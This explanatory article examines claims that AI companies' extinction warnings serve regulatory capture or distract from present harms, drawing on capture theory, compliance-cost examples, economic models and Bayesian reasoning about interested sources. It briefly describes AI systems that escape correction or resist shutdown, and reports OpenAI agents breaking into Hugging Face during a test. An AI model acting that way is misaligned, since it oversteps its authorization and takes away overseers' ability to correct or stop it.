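# Existential Risk from AI, Regulatory Capture, and the Dispute over Present and Future Harms

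## The two accusations and the terms they use

Some people who build artificial intelligence warn that it could one day wipe out humanity. Their critics make two accusations. The first is that these warnings help large AI companies obtain the regulation they want. The second is that the warnings draw attention away from the harm AI systems do now. Defenders answer that the warnings are sincere and well founded, that most AI companies have lobbied against strict rules, and that governments can deal with present harm and future catastrophe together. The dispute is about motives, rules and priorities, so two people could agree on how likely a catastrophe is and still take opposite sides.

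### Existential risk and present harms

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term in this wide sense, which includes the permanent collapse of civilization and inescapable dystopias. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) mentions Ord's usage but narrows it to extinction, because that is what most people in the AI debate mean by the term. Many of them also use it to mean a loss of human control over AI, usually as the step before extinction.

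Swoboda and colleagues describe two routes to such an outcome. In the first, people cause the disaster with AI's help, by accident or on purpose. For example, a model might give a small group the expertise to make a biological weapon. In the second, an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human interests, and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. The second route usually presupposes a system at least as capable as people at most tasks, which is one reason critics call it speculative.

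Neither side uses these words carefully. Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern AI research who takes the danger seriously, has used "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" almost interchangeably. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, has done the same with "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" while arguing that governments should worry about other problems.

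*Present harms* are the harms AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud, labour exploitation and harm to children. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) begins with a similar list that includes threats to copyright, elections and consumer protection. The linguist Emily Bender adds damage to the environment. The line between present harms and existential risk is unclear in places, since criminals already use AI and the first route to extinction is a much worse version of that misuse.

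### Regulatory capture

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, describe regulatory capture as industry co-opting regulation to put private welfare ahead of public welfare. Their formal definition requires a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers.

The definition excludes much of what people casually call capture. It does not cover a company persuading lawmakers to pass a good law, lawmakers writing a bad law on their own, or a failed attempt at capture, however cynical. Wei and colleagues also consider some industry participation desirable, particularly in AI, where companies have much of the technical knowledge that regulators lack.

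The first condition is difficult to apply because people disagree about what AI regulation is for, and Wei and colleagues decline to settle which outcomes should count as capture. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore explain what policy would have served the public better, but most people who make the charge do not.

Capture also comes in two opposite forms. In *entry-barrier capture*, established companies obtain strict rules that keep competitors out. The economist George Stigler set out this classic model in 1971. The standard example is a licensing requirement. A policy analyst quoted in TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* pointed out that big firms have the capital and staff to absorb the cost of compliance, while start-ups may not. Lawmakers can try to limit this effect with a *threshold*, a level of computing power, cost or revenue below which a rule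 does not apply.

In *weakening capture*, companies obtain weak rules, exemptions or no rules. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, give an example from before the current AI boom. In 2019, as campaigners pressed for bans on facial recognition in policing and other sensitive areas, several technology companies began to say they favoured regulation. Washington state eventually passed a law, supported by Microsoft, that provided for optional audits instead of the ban on police use that many advocates had wanted. The three authors feared a similar outcome nationally, in which a federal law would require some basic disclosures from AI companies and stop states from requiring more. Blocking or overriding state laws through a federal measure is called *preemption*.

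According to Wei and colleagues, most commentators on AI policy use "capture" to mean only the entry-barrier kind. The academic literature now covers both kinds, however, and most of the experts they interviewed worried more about rules that are too weak. Birhane and colleagues use the word mainly for rules that are diluted, delayed or unenforced. They cite the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Industry took part in the drafting, and successive drafts grew weaker until protections for human rights became optional.

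"Regulatory capture" can refer to opposite complaints, and evidence for one may count against the other. A company that spends heavily to defeat a licensing bill is a poor example of entry-barrier capture but possibly a good example of weakening capture. A company could also attempt both, by supporting a licence that rivals would struggle to get and asking for lenient treatment once it holds one itself.

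### How the accusations became prominent in 2023

The accusations became famous after the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023. The signatories called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) includes the text and lists the leading signatories.

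Bengio signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field, who had just left Google. So did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Those three ran *frontier AI companies*, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and their signatures gave the critics something to attack. No leader of Meta signed, as the press release pointed out. The organiser, the Center for AI Safety, did not ask anyone to choose between present and future harms. It wrote that the harms people around the world already felt also had to be addressed, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, named misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks.

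The distraction accusation came first. At the human rights conference RightsCon in June 2023, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru questioned whether the worry about AI causing human extinction deserved serious attention. According to Swoboda and colleagues, she saw this worry as a diversion by the same people who were putting large sums into AI companies.

The capture accusation reached a wide audience in October, shortly before the British government's international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that regulating AI research could lead to regulatory capture under the guise of safety, and called the idea that today's AI could annihilate humanity "preposterous", as reported in The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. On 29 October, in posts that DailyAI reproduced, LeCun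 wrote that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were engaged in "massive corporate lobbying" and were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". LeCun said that if they succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI.

Andrew Ng, who cofounded the Google Brain research team and had once taught Altman, made much the same charge to the Australian Financial Review within days. Ng said some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". By open source, Ng and LeCun chiefly meant *open-weight models*, the more exact term for models whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify them. Business Insider reported that Ng was particularly worried that fear of extinction would lead governments to require licences for AI and so crush innovation.

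The accused and their allies replied at once. Hassabis told CNBC that DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture. Hinton said he had left a big company so he could speak freely, which did not fit with a big-company conspiracy, according to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023).

LeCun had an interest too, since Meta's strategy relied on open-weight models and rules against them would have hurt it. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate accusations of capture for this reason, and cite LeCun's among their examples.

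Both accusations returned in force in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned over the danger and Amodei called for slower frontier development (GZERO Media, *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t*). In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, told the two companies to slow down and ask for nothing in return. On 1 October, Goodman (2026) published *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, an interview in which Gebru spoke of regulatory capture.

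### Effects and motives

The *capture claim* can mean either that existential-risk warnings help AI companies achieve regulatory capture or that the companies issue the warnings for that purpose. People conflate the two.

The version about effects can be made without claiming that anyone intends capture. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* grants that Amodei "may indeed have some benevolent intentions" but argues that the proposed rules would still produce a cartel, because new companies could not bear the burden. LeCun made the same kind of accusation to Hinton, writing that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently" helping those who wanted to ban open research. But he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of trying to bring capture about. Ng also alleged intent when he said that companies were creating the fear.

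Either version can be true without the other. A researcher who neither owns shares nor works in the industry may, through sincere warnings, frighten a parliament into passing a licensing law that only a few very large companies can satisfy. That would be capture in effect, provided the companies helped shape the law and the law was a bad one. A company might also talk up the risk of extinction in the hope of getting such a law, but fail because lawmakers ignored it or wrote a sensible law instead. No capture would have taken place, even though the company's motive was as bad as the critics think.

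The *distraction claim* is that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms, and it divides in the same way. Before the 2023 summit, Gomez described only an effect, saying that existential risk, as a subject for public policy, "forms a distraction" from risks that are "much more tangible and immediate". Bender goes further and describes a tactic. In remarks to the BBC that appear in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender said the companies were telling people to "look over here" and ignore the environmental destruction and the exploited workers.

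The distraction accusation, too, can be about effect or intent, and either can be present without the other. A newspaper has limited space, so sincere coverage of extinction could displace a story about a faulty welfare algorithm without anyone having planned it. A company could also plan a diversion that backfires. Swoboda and colleagues think this is a real danger for any company that tried, since alarm about future AI would probably make politicians keener to regulate existing AI.

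Motives are also harder to sort into honest and dishonest than the dispute suggests. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argues that technology companies cultivated a myth of their own genius so successfully that they now seem to believe it. People who believed the myth would be sincere, and their sincerity would still be good for business. Evidence that an executive is sincere therefore counts against the claim about motives but not the claim about effects.

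None of these versions implies that the risk is unreal. LeCun and Ng made their accusations while also denying the danger, which makes the two claims look like one argument, but the denial needs its own support. Makers of fire sprinklers profit from strict building codes, but fire is still a real danger. A real danger would not clear the companies either, since it would give them a better pretext than an invented one.

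Critics often make a third accusation alongside these two, that companies call their products dangerous to make them sound powerful and so attract customers and investors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, separates this charge of hype from those of distraction and capture, and rejects all three. The hype charge is about sales, so it could be true of a company that wanted no regulation at all.

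### Who makes the accusations

Three loose groups take part in the dispute. The *AI safety camp* consists of researchers and advocates, including Hinton, Bengio and the Center for AI Safety, who prioritize preventing catastrophic or existential outcomes. The *AI ethics camp*, which includes Gebru and Bender, prioritizes addressing present harms and holding AI companies accountable. *Accelerationists* want faster AI development with little regulation. One of the best known is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who has suggested that slowing AI down is akin to murder. Not everyone fits into one of these groups. LeCun, for example, opposed rules on research and development in 2023 but had no objection to regulating finished products such as driver-assistance systems.

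The distraction claim comes mostly from the ethics camp. The capture claim comes from both the ethics camp and the accelerationists, but they want opposite remedies. Accelerationists generally use "capture" to mean the entry-barrier kind, and they want fewer rules. Writers closer to the ethics camp want more rules, drafted by someone other than the companies. In the interview with Goodman, Gebru complained that AI executives were lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid liability under existing law, which is a charge of weakening capture. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

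## How safety rules could protect large AI companies

Companies usually complain about regulation, so the claim that some of them want it needs an explanation. Economists offered one about fifty years before the current argument over AI, and the claim of regulatory capture still depends on it.

### Why an industry might want regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler began with governments' power to coerce, which companies lack. A government can tax people, forbid them to enter a trade and fix the prices they charge. He expected industries to compete for the use of this power, and concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit.

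Stigler used American quotas on imported oil to explain why an industry with political influence often doesn't ask for cash. The quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. Half that sum in cash would have suited the industry equally well, but refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new company that entered the business. He therefore proposed that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk carriers since its creation in 1938.

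A rule can keep competitors out without mentioning them. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, and one respectable reason was that heavy trucks damage roads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more. The lower limit applied to the trucks that competed with the railways, although the others would wear out the road too.

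Voters put up with such rules because each of them loses so little. For a shopper, getting rid of a truck limit would not be worth the effort of learning about it and campaigning against it. A few companies with a lot at stake can organise much more easily, a point Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson (ProMarket, 2021).

Stigler's evidence was weaker than his claim. He tested the theory on occupational licences, expecting larger and more urban occupations to have won them earlier, but over half of his coefficients were not statistically significant. He "overclaims", according to an anniversary essay in ProMarket. The economist Sam Peltzman has defended a milder version, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises. Rules that do good on balance can still favour big companies. Drug makers must prove that a new medicine is safe and effective, which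 a large firm can afford more easily than a small innovator. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their cost led many small banks to leave the business.

Peltzman's version is more useful for AI because a safety rule could both prevent real disasters and hold back small companies. Such a rule would count as capture under Wei and colleagues' definition only if it left the public worse off.

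In *Regulatory Capture: A Review* (2006), Ernesto Dal Bó distinguished a narrow meaning of the term, in which regulated monopolies manipulate the agency that supervises them, from a broad one, in which special interests influence any kind of state intervention. Most of the AI dispute falls under the broad meaning, because few agencies yet supervise frontier AI companies. Much of the research that Dal Bó reviewed concerns information. An agency often knows more about a company's costs and risks than the legislature does, so the company gains if it can get agency officials to withhold this information, perhaps with the prospect of well-paid jobs later.

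Steven Salop and David Scheffman described the idea of *raising rivals' costs* in 1983. A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs enough. The competitors then have to charge more or leave the market, and the company wins their customers or raises its prices. A company may therefore support an expensive rule out of self-interest, so its support alone proves little about its motive.

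### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle gave the theory its best-known example in 1983. Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported it because it closed the legal shops for a day. The two groups did not have to conspire. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could state in public, and the bootleggers could offer them money.

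In June 2023 Marc Andreessen applied this image to AI in an essay, "Why AI Will Save the World". He regarded the alarm about AI as a moral panic. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he called those who spread the panic "Baptists" and those who took advantage of it "Bootleggers". The bootleggers were chief executives who would earn more if regulation sheltered them from start-ups and open-source competitors. His remedy, quoted by The Decoder, was to let big companies build AI aggressively but not let them "achieve regulatory capture". On a podcast the next month, he said that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel" in which an AI business would need "fleets of lawyers" (Fortune, 2023). R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists.

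Yandle's analogy fits AI awkwardly because Altman and Amodei sell the technology they warn about, whereas his Baptists did not sell drink. Andreessen suggested that anyone who received a salary or grant for spreading alarm was probably a bootlegger too. By that standard, he also has a conflict of interest, because his firm invests in AI start-ups that could gain from light regulation.

Yandle's theory is more helpful as a guide to the details of a law. A Baptist who wants less drinking might accept a high tax on alcohol instead of a Sunday ban, but a bootlegger needs a rule that closes the competing shop. If AI companies are acting as bootleggers, they should care much more about the form a safety rule takes than about whether it makes anyone safer.

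### What makes AI prone to capture

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture, in which powerful organisations use regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. He bases this on the technology's complexity, the high stakes and the concentration of power in a few large companies.

The complexity of AI gives the companies an advantage because officials have to ask them what a new model can do and which tests would reveal a danger. Rapid change adds to this advantage, since a rule that refers to today's training methods may be obsolete in two years and each revision gives companies another chance to lobby. Agencies may also stop revising their rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes how rulemaking in the United States has become so slow and legally risky that agencies turn to informal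 guidance, which the public finds harder to follow.

Concentration helps companies lobby because, as Olson argued, small groups organize more easily than large ones. Five companies can agree on a position more easily than five thousand can. Concentration also leaves each company with plenty of money to spend on lobbying. Callander (2025) describes how the firms in a new technology become an interest group whose political influence grows with their market. High stakes may also increase the risk of capture, because a frightened legislature might grant an agency powers that it would otherwise refuse, and whoever influenced the agency could then use those powers.

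Some of the theory suggests that AI regulation would be harder to capture. Stigler's mechanism depends on inattentive voters, but AI is a prominent subject, and the surveys that Metcalf cites found between 62% and 79% support for regulating it. However, people who favour regulation in general may still never read a clause about audit standards. Stigler also found that occupations that sold their services to businesses were less likely to be licensed, because businesses had the incentive and the means to object. Many customers for AI models are businesses, which would have reason to oppose a licensing scheme that raised prices, as would investors in start-ups.

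Metcalf reviews several proposals for preventing capture and finds them insufficient or underdeveloped. Wei and colleagues are more hopeful about a set of reforms: technical experts inside government, research funding from outside the industry, better access for civil society, and stricter ethics and transparency requirements. These would reduce governments' dependence on companies' knowledge, but slowly, because governments have to hire from the same small pool of experts as the companies. A legislature that wants to pass a law this year can't wait for the government to build that expertise.

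### A compliance bill and a threshold

A safety rule could become an entry barrier if complying costs the same for developers of every size. To illustrate with hypothetical figures, suppose a law costs every AI developer $10 million a year in testing, paperwork and legal advice. That is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, and 20% for one that takes in $50 million. The expense would barely affect the large company but might take the small one's whole profit.

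Lawmakers could add a threshold, so that the law applies only to companies with revenue of $500 million or more.

| Annual revenue | Cost without a threshold | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | none |
| $499 million | about 2% | none |
| $501 million | about 2% | about 2% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The threshold removes the heaviest part of the burden, but a company owes $10 million once its revenue passes $500 million. If it keeps 20% of its revenue as profit, it earns about $100 million just below the threshold and must reach $550 million in revenue before it earns that much again. Between those two revenue levels, it earns less than it did just below the threshold. Some companies would delay a product to stay under the threshold, and others might sell themselves to a much larger company that already pays. Lawmakers can reduce the jump in costs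 by phasing in the duties.

The law can hurt even a company far below the threshold. Suppose the $50 million company builds its product on an open-weight model that a much larger developer gives away. The law makes the large developer responsible for whatever people do with the model after its release. Nobody can recall published parameters or supervise every copy, so the developer stops publishing them. The small company must now rent access to a closed model from a company it hoped to compete with, for, say, $5 million a year. It spends nothing on compliance, but the law has cost it 10% of its revenue.

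A revenue threshold could also weaken safety, because a start-up with billions from investors but no revenue could train a very dangerous model and remain exempt. A threshold based on computing power would cover that start-up, but it might also make the company pay the full cost of compliance before it had earned anything. Whichever measure lawmakers choose, they have to decide how much danger to accept from small developers in return for more competition.

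### Who bears the cost of different rules

The example assumes a fixed cost, which is the kind that hurts small companies most. Real proposals vary a good deal in this respect.

| Rule | Who pays, and when | Effect on small developers | Effect on open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | The applicant, before it may train or sell a model | Heavy: fixed costs, plus months without income | May rule it out, if the applicant must guarantee later uses |
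| Transparency duties | The developer, in staff time | Light, unless the reports are long and frequent | Small, as open developers already publish a lot |
| Outside audits | Usually the developer, for each model or each year | Moderate to heavy, and worse if auditors are scarce | Manageable before release, difficult for altered copies |
| Product liability | Whoever the court holds responsible, after harm | Uncertain: little until a claim, then possibly ruin | Depends on whether developers answer for other people's changes |

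Expressing the cost of licensing as a percentage of revenue leaves out the effect of delay. An established company can sell its existing model while it waits for permission to offer the next one, but a newcomer has to pay its staff while it has nothing to sell.

Audits can help or hurt a newcomer. A hospital choosing between a famous supplier and an unknown one can't easily judge whose model is safer, so it will probably pick the famous one. A credible certificate would let the unknown company compete on the quality of its work. But if only a few auditors exist and the largest companies book them for the year, start-ups can't get the certificate, which puts them at a further disadvantage.

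Liability comes closest to charging companies for the harm they do. But a small company can escape much of it through bankruptcy, because a victim with a $1 billion claim can't collect it from a company worth $50 million. This gives small companies an advantage over large ones, the reverse of an entry barrier. Compulsory insurance would remove that advantage but bring back a cost that falls hardest on companies without a track record. Dickinson prefers general law, including ordinary tort claims, to special AI statutes, which he expects established companies to shape.

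A developer with few competitors can pass the cost of an audit on to its customers, but a start-up competing for its first contracts usually has to absorb it.

### The case against licensing, and the replies

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) makes one of the fullest arguments that licensing would concentrate power. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, wrote it in response to a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models, enforced by a supervisory authority or through licences. Many of the white paper's authors had connections to OpenAI and Google.

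He begins by comparing a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen. Nobody can guarantee that such a tool will never do harm, so a regulator who demands a guarantee will end up keeping the tool from the public. The public then gets a restricted service, such as a chatbot, while a few companies keep the full model. Those companies can study the model's parameters, retrain it for new purposes and use it to build a better successor, so their lead grows. A licensing board would widen that lead by requiring newcomers to apply for permission to catch up. Because the board would decide who may build the most powerful technology in the world, everyone with money or ambition would try to influence it.

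Howard's argument is compatible with the view that AI could be catastrophic. If progress stalls, he writes, some capture of a fairly valuable market would be regrettable but tolerable. He worries more about what happens if AI becomes as powerful as the safety camp expects, because a handful of companies with sole access to it could then become stronger than any state. He would regulate uses of AI in high-risk fields, make those responsible for harm liable, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and protect that infrastructure directly, for example in chemical laboratories.

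The weakest step in Howard's argument is his claim that developing a model cannot be harmful because models do harm only when someone uses them. He himself says that models are easy to copy and that criminals will try to steal them. If so, a dangerous model creates a risk as soon as it exists, before any rule about its use can apply. Open release would give defenders better tools, as he hopes, but attackers would get the same ones. Whether the defenders would win probably depends on whether the threat is a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

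Thresholds partly answer the argument about competition. *Safety versus performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2025) goes further and shows how strict treatment of large companies could help newcomers. In its mathematical model, an established company and a new one each divide their training data between performance and safety. The established company must meet a stricter safety standard because the public and regulators watch it more closely, and this reduces its performance. The new company can therefore match its performance with a limited amount of data, even if the established company has an unlimited supply. This advantage shrinks as the two standards converge, and it has a drawback, since the newcomer competes partly by being less safe. The model uses linear regression, which is much simpler than training a real chatbot, so it shows that the effect is possible but not how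 large it would be.

Other rules could help challengers more directly. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* argues that the present structure of the AI market may itself hold back companies that build on others' models, and that regulation could give them more room to compete. It also suggests that open-source development may be an imperfect substitute for other kinds of competition. A start-up with free access to a model's parameters still needs chips and data centres to run it.

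Capital is a large barrier to entry even without a licensing requirement. Howard put the cost of training GPT-4 at around $100 million. For a company that spends $1 billion on training, a $10 million compliance bill would add 1% to that cost. The paperwork alone would not be much of an obstacle to such a company, though a licensing board could still hold it back by refusing or delaying its application.

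Dean Ball, a policy analyst who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, objects that technology firms have rarely lobbied for regulatory moats, meaning rules that keep competitors out. That history makes the entry-barrier story less likely to begin with, though AI companies could be an exception. But Ball is also critical of the idea of a frontier AI agency. In *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, he imagines one facing some of the state's most powerful political forces during a perceived AI crisis. With its budget at risk, the agency starts to see the safety certifications it has on file as a way to show that it can cooperate. An agency in that position might bend its rules for anyone who could threaten it, not only AI companies.

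### Rules that fall on the customer

A large developer may also care more about who has to obey a safety rule than about whether the rule exists. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies this with a formal model in which one company, the *generalist*, builds a general-purpose AI model and another, the *specialist*, adapts it to a field such as medicine.

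The regulator moves first by setting a minimum level of safety, or floor, for one company or both. The two companies then agree on how to share the revenue. The generalist decides how much to invest in safety, and the specialist, who can see the result, then decides how much to add. If either company walks away, both get nothing.

In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it contributes. Let *g* be the generalist's contribution and *s* the final level. If they share revenue equally, their profits are:

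- Generalist: ½*s* − *g*²
- Specialist: ½*s* − (*s* − *g*)²

Without regulation, each company invests in safety until another unit would cost more than the company's half of the revenue that unit brings. Each stops at 0.25, so final safety is 0.50 and each earns 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist, but not the generalist, to reach a safety level of at least 0.49, slightly below the product's current 0.50. The generalist can then invest nothing and leave the specialist to supply all 0.49. The specialist's costs rise to 0.2401 against revenue of 0.245, so it still makes a tiny profit and has a reason to stay. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245, while final safety falls to 0.49.

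With these numbers, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, by up to a quarter. A floor at or above the unregulated level can't lower safety, which is why Laufer and colleagues speak of *weak* regulation. A strict floor on the specialist alone would make the product safer, but it would also strongly favor the generalist. At a floor of 1, the generalist would contribute about 0.29 and earn about 0.41, and the specialist would earn nothing.

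Setting safety floors for both companies gives a fairer result. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than without regulation. The companies could not reach this result through a promise alone, because the specialist moves last and would profit from adding less than agreed. The generalist would expect that and cut its own investment, unless a law made the specialist's promise credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies openly call for regulation, an explanation that does not require regulatory capture.

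*The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (2026), the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, extends the result to products that differ in performance as well as safety. It presents the effect as a possibility, not a measurement of any actual law, and the range of floors that backfire can be narrow. The basic model also has only one generalist. If specialists could choose between several, they might favour those that had invested in safety, which would weaken the effect. The model doesn't allow new companies to enter, so it can't show whether a rule would keep competitors out.

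Laufer and colleagues compare their result with California's Proposition 22, a 2020 ballot measure that gave drivers for app-based platforms some minimum benefits but classified them as contractors instead of employees. The platforms spent record amounts to pass it. A company can spend heavily in favour of a regulation because the regulation leaves most of the responsibility with somebody else.

### How to tell the two forms of capture apart

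Companies lobby in both entry-barrier capture and weakening capture, so what they ask for is better evidence of which is happening than the lobbying itself. A company that wanted to keep competitors out would favour licences, high fixed costs and limits on open-weight release, and would resist thresholds that exempted small rivals. A company that wanted weak rules would ask for voluntary standards, later deadlines, smaller penalties, duties that fell on its customers, or preemption of stricter state laws.

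The positions of smaller companies also help show whether a bill protects large ones. A bill may well be a barrier to entry if the largest companies support it while start-ups and open-weight developers fight it. If large and small companies fight it together, they probably regard it as a cost to all of them, and weakening it would hurt the people it was meant to protect.

Successive drafts of a bill can show how companies influenced it. As the bill advances, weakening capture should lower compliance costs for the largest companies, while entry-barrier capture should raise them for newcomers, perhaps by removing an exemption. A company's final endorsement may be misleading, because a company can spend months getting the strictest clauses removed and then announce that it supports regulation.

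If regulatory capture has turned a safety law into a barrier to competitors, there should be fewer new developers and higher prices after it takes effect, and the largest companies should defend it against repeal. If capture has instead weakened the law, inspections should be few, fines should be trivial, and companies should barely change how they test their models. The number of new developers is hard to interpret in frontier AI because the cost of training keeps most of them out anyway, so a fair test would compare places with and without the law.

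A company's support for a costly rule that applies to itself but exempts its small competitors fits neither form very well. Raising rivals' costs could still explain that support if the target were another large company. A company that already runs the required tests would pay almost nothing extra, while an equally large competitor that had skipped them would pay the full cost.

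## Does a company's interest in a warning count against the warning?

A company that profits from a safety rule has a reason to exaggerate the danger the rule addresses. Some critics go further and conclude from the profit that the danger is imaginary, or that the company doesn't believe in it. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute commented that people should see such announcements only as a way to manufacture public trust.

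### The genetic fallacy

Judging a belief true or false by how someone came to hold it is usually a mistake, which logicians call the *genetic fallacy*. *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) gives the example of a politician who adopts a position on gun control because a study shows that her constituents won't elect her otherwise. Her position could still be right, and it wouldn't become right if taking it had lost her campaign money.

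The origin of a belief can be evidence that it is true. If someone believes that a cat is on the mat because she sees it from a few feet away in daylight, the cat is probably there. Using a belief's origin as evidence against it is harder. Wishful thinking is unreliable, but wishful thinkers are sometimes right, so learning that a belief began as a wish removes a reason to hold it without showing that it is false. To show that, the belief would have to come from a source that is wrong more often than right, which Klement calls *anti-reliable*. His examples include teenagers determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe.

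A speaker's interests still affect how much to trust the speaker. Aikin (2025) points out in *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments* that anyone who accepts a claim on an expert's word relies on the expert to be competent, sincere and fair. A conflict of interest is a reason to seek confirmation elsewhere. It matters less when the expert offers an argument, because listeners can examine the argument themselves.

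For example, the argument that a capable AI system would resist attempts to switch it off is equally good or bad whether Altman or Bengio makes it. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) rightly answers the argument on its merits, objecting that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. The objection isn't conclusive, because a system could do harm by acting as if it had goals. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in pursuit of a goal in a test.

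Listeners can't always check an argument fully, because they may not know what the speaker has left out. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026), GPT-4's *system card*, a document its developer published to describe the model's training and failures, included a frightening story about the model but left out that people had prompted the model and intervened along the way. That omission gives readers good reason to ask what the company stood to gain.

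### A worked example

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much weight to give a warning from a company that stands to gain from it. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) applies the theorem to the reliability of sources. The central quantity is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the chance that the speaker would give the warning if the risk were serious, divided by the chance that the speaker would give it if the risk were not serious.

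The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is serious. A company that gains from alarm would warn with probability 0.9 if the risk is serious and 0.6 if it is not. In 1,000 imaginary cases, the risk is serious in 100, and the company warns in 90 of those. It also warns in 540 of the other 900 cases. The risk is therefore serious in 90 of the 630 cases with a warning, or about 14%:

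P(serious | warning) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 0.14

A disinterested expert is more cautious about warning, and would warn with probability 0.6 if the risk is serious and 0.1 if it is not. This expert would warn in 150 cases, and the risk is serious in 60 of them, or 40%.

| Speaker (illustrative) | Chance of warning if the risk is serious | Chance of warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the warning |
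|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that gains from alarm | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | about 14% |
| Disinterested expert | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 40% |
| Company that warns regardless | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 10% |
| Company that hides real dangers and boasts of false ones | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | about 7% |

The company's interest makes its warning much weaker evidence than the expert's, but the warning still raises the probability that the risk is serious. If the company would warn whether or not the risk was serious, the listener's estimate should stay at her initial 10%. A warning should lower her estimate only if the company is more likely to warn when the risk is not serious than when it is.

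A company's warning would be evidence against the danger it describes if the company hid real dangers for fear of lawsuits and talked up false ones. Cigarette makers had a strong motive to hide a real danger. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) recounts how their executives met in New York in December 1953 and decided to respond to the scientific findings by calling for more research. He contrasts them with AI companies, which he says flood the public with possible future risks. To show that AI companies' warnings are anti-reliable in this way, a critic would need evidence that the companies stay silent about real dangers they find.

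People seem to reason roughly this way. *Because Hitler did it!* (Harris, Hsu and Madsen, 2012) reports three experiments on arguments that condemn an idea by its association with Hitler. People's judgments responded to the probabilities that matter in a Bayesian analysis.

### Company heads

If warnings about existential risk from AI benefited every large technology company, most of their leaders would be giving them. In December 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely reviewed what the heads of the largest companies had said and reported in The Obsolete Newsletter that only Elon Musk had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large AI models, had compared the technology to a microwave oven.

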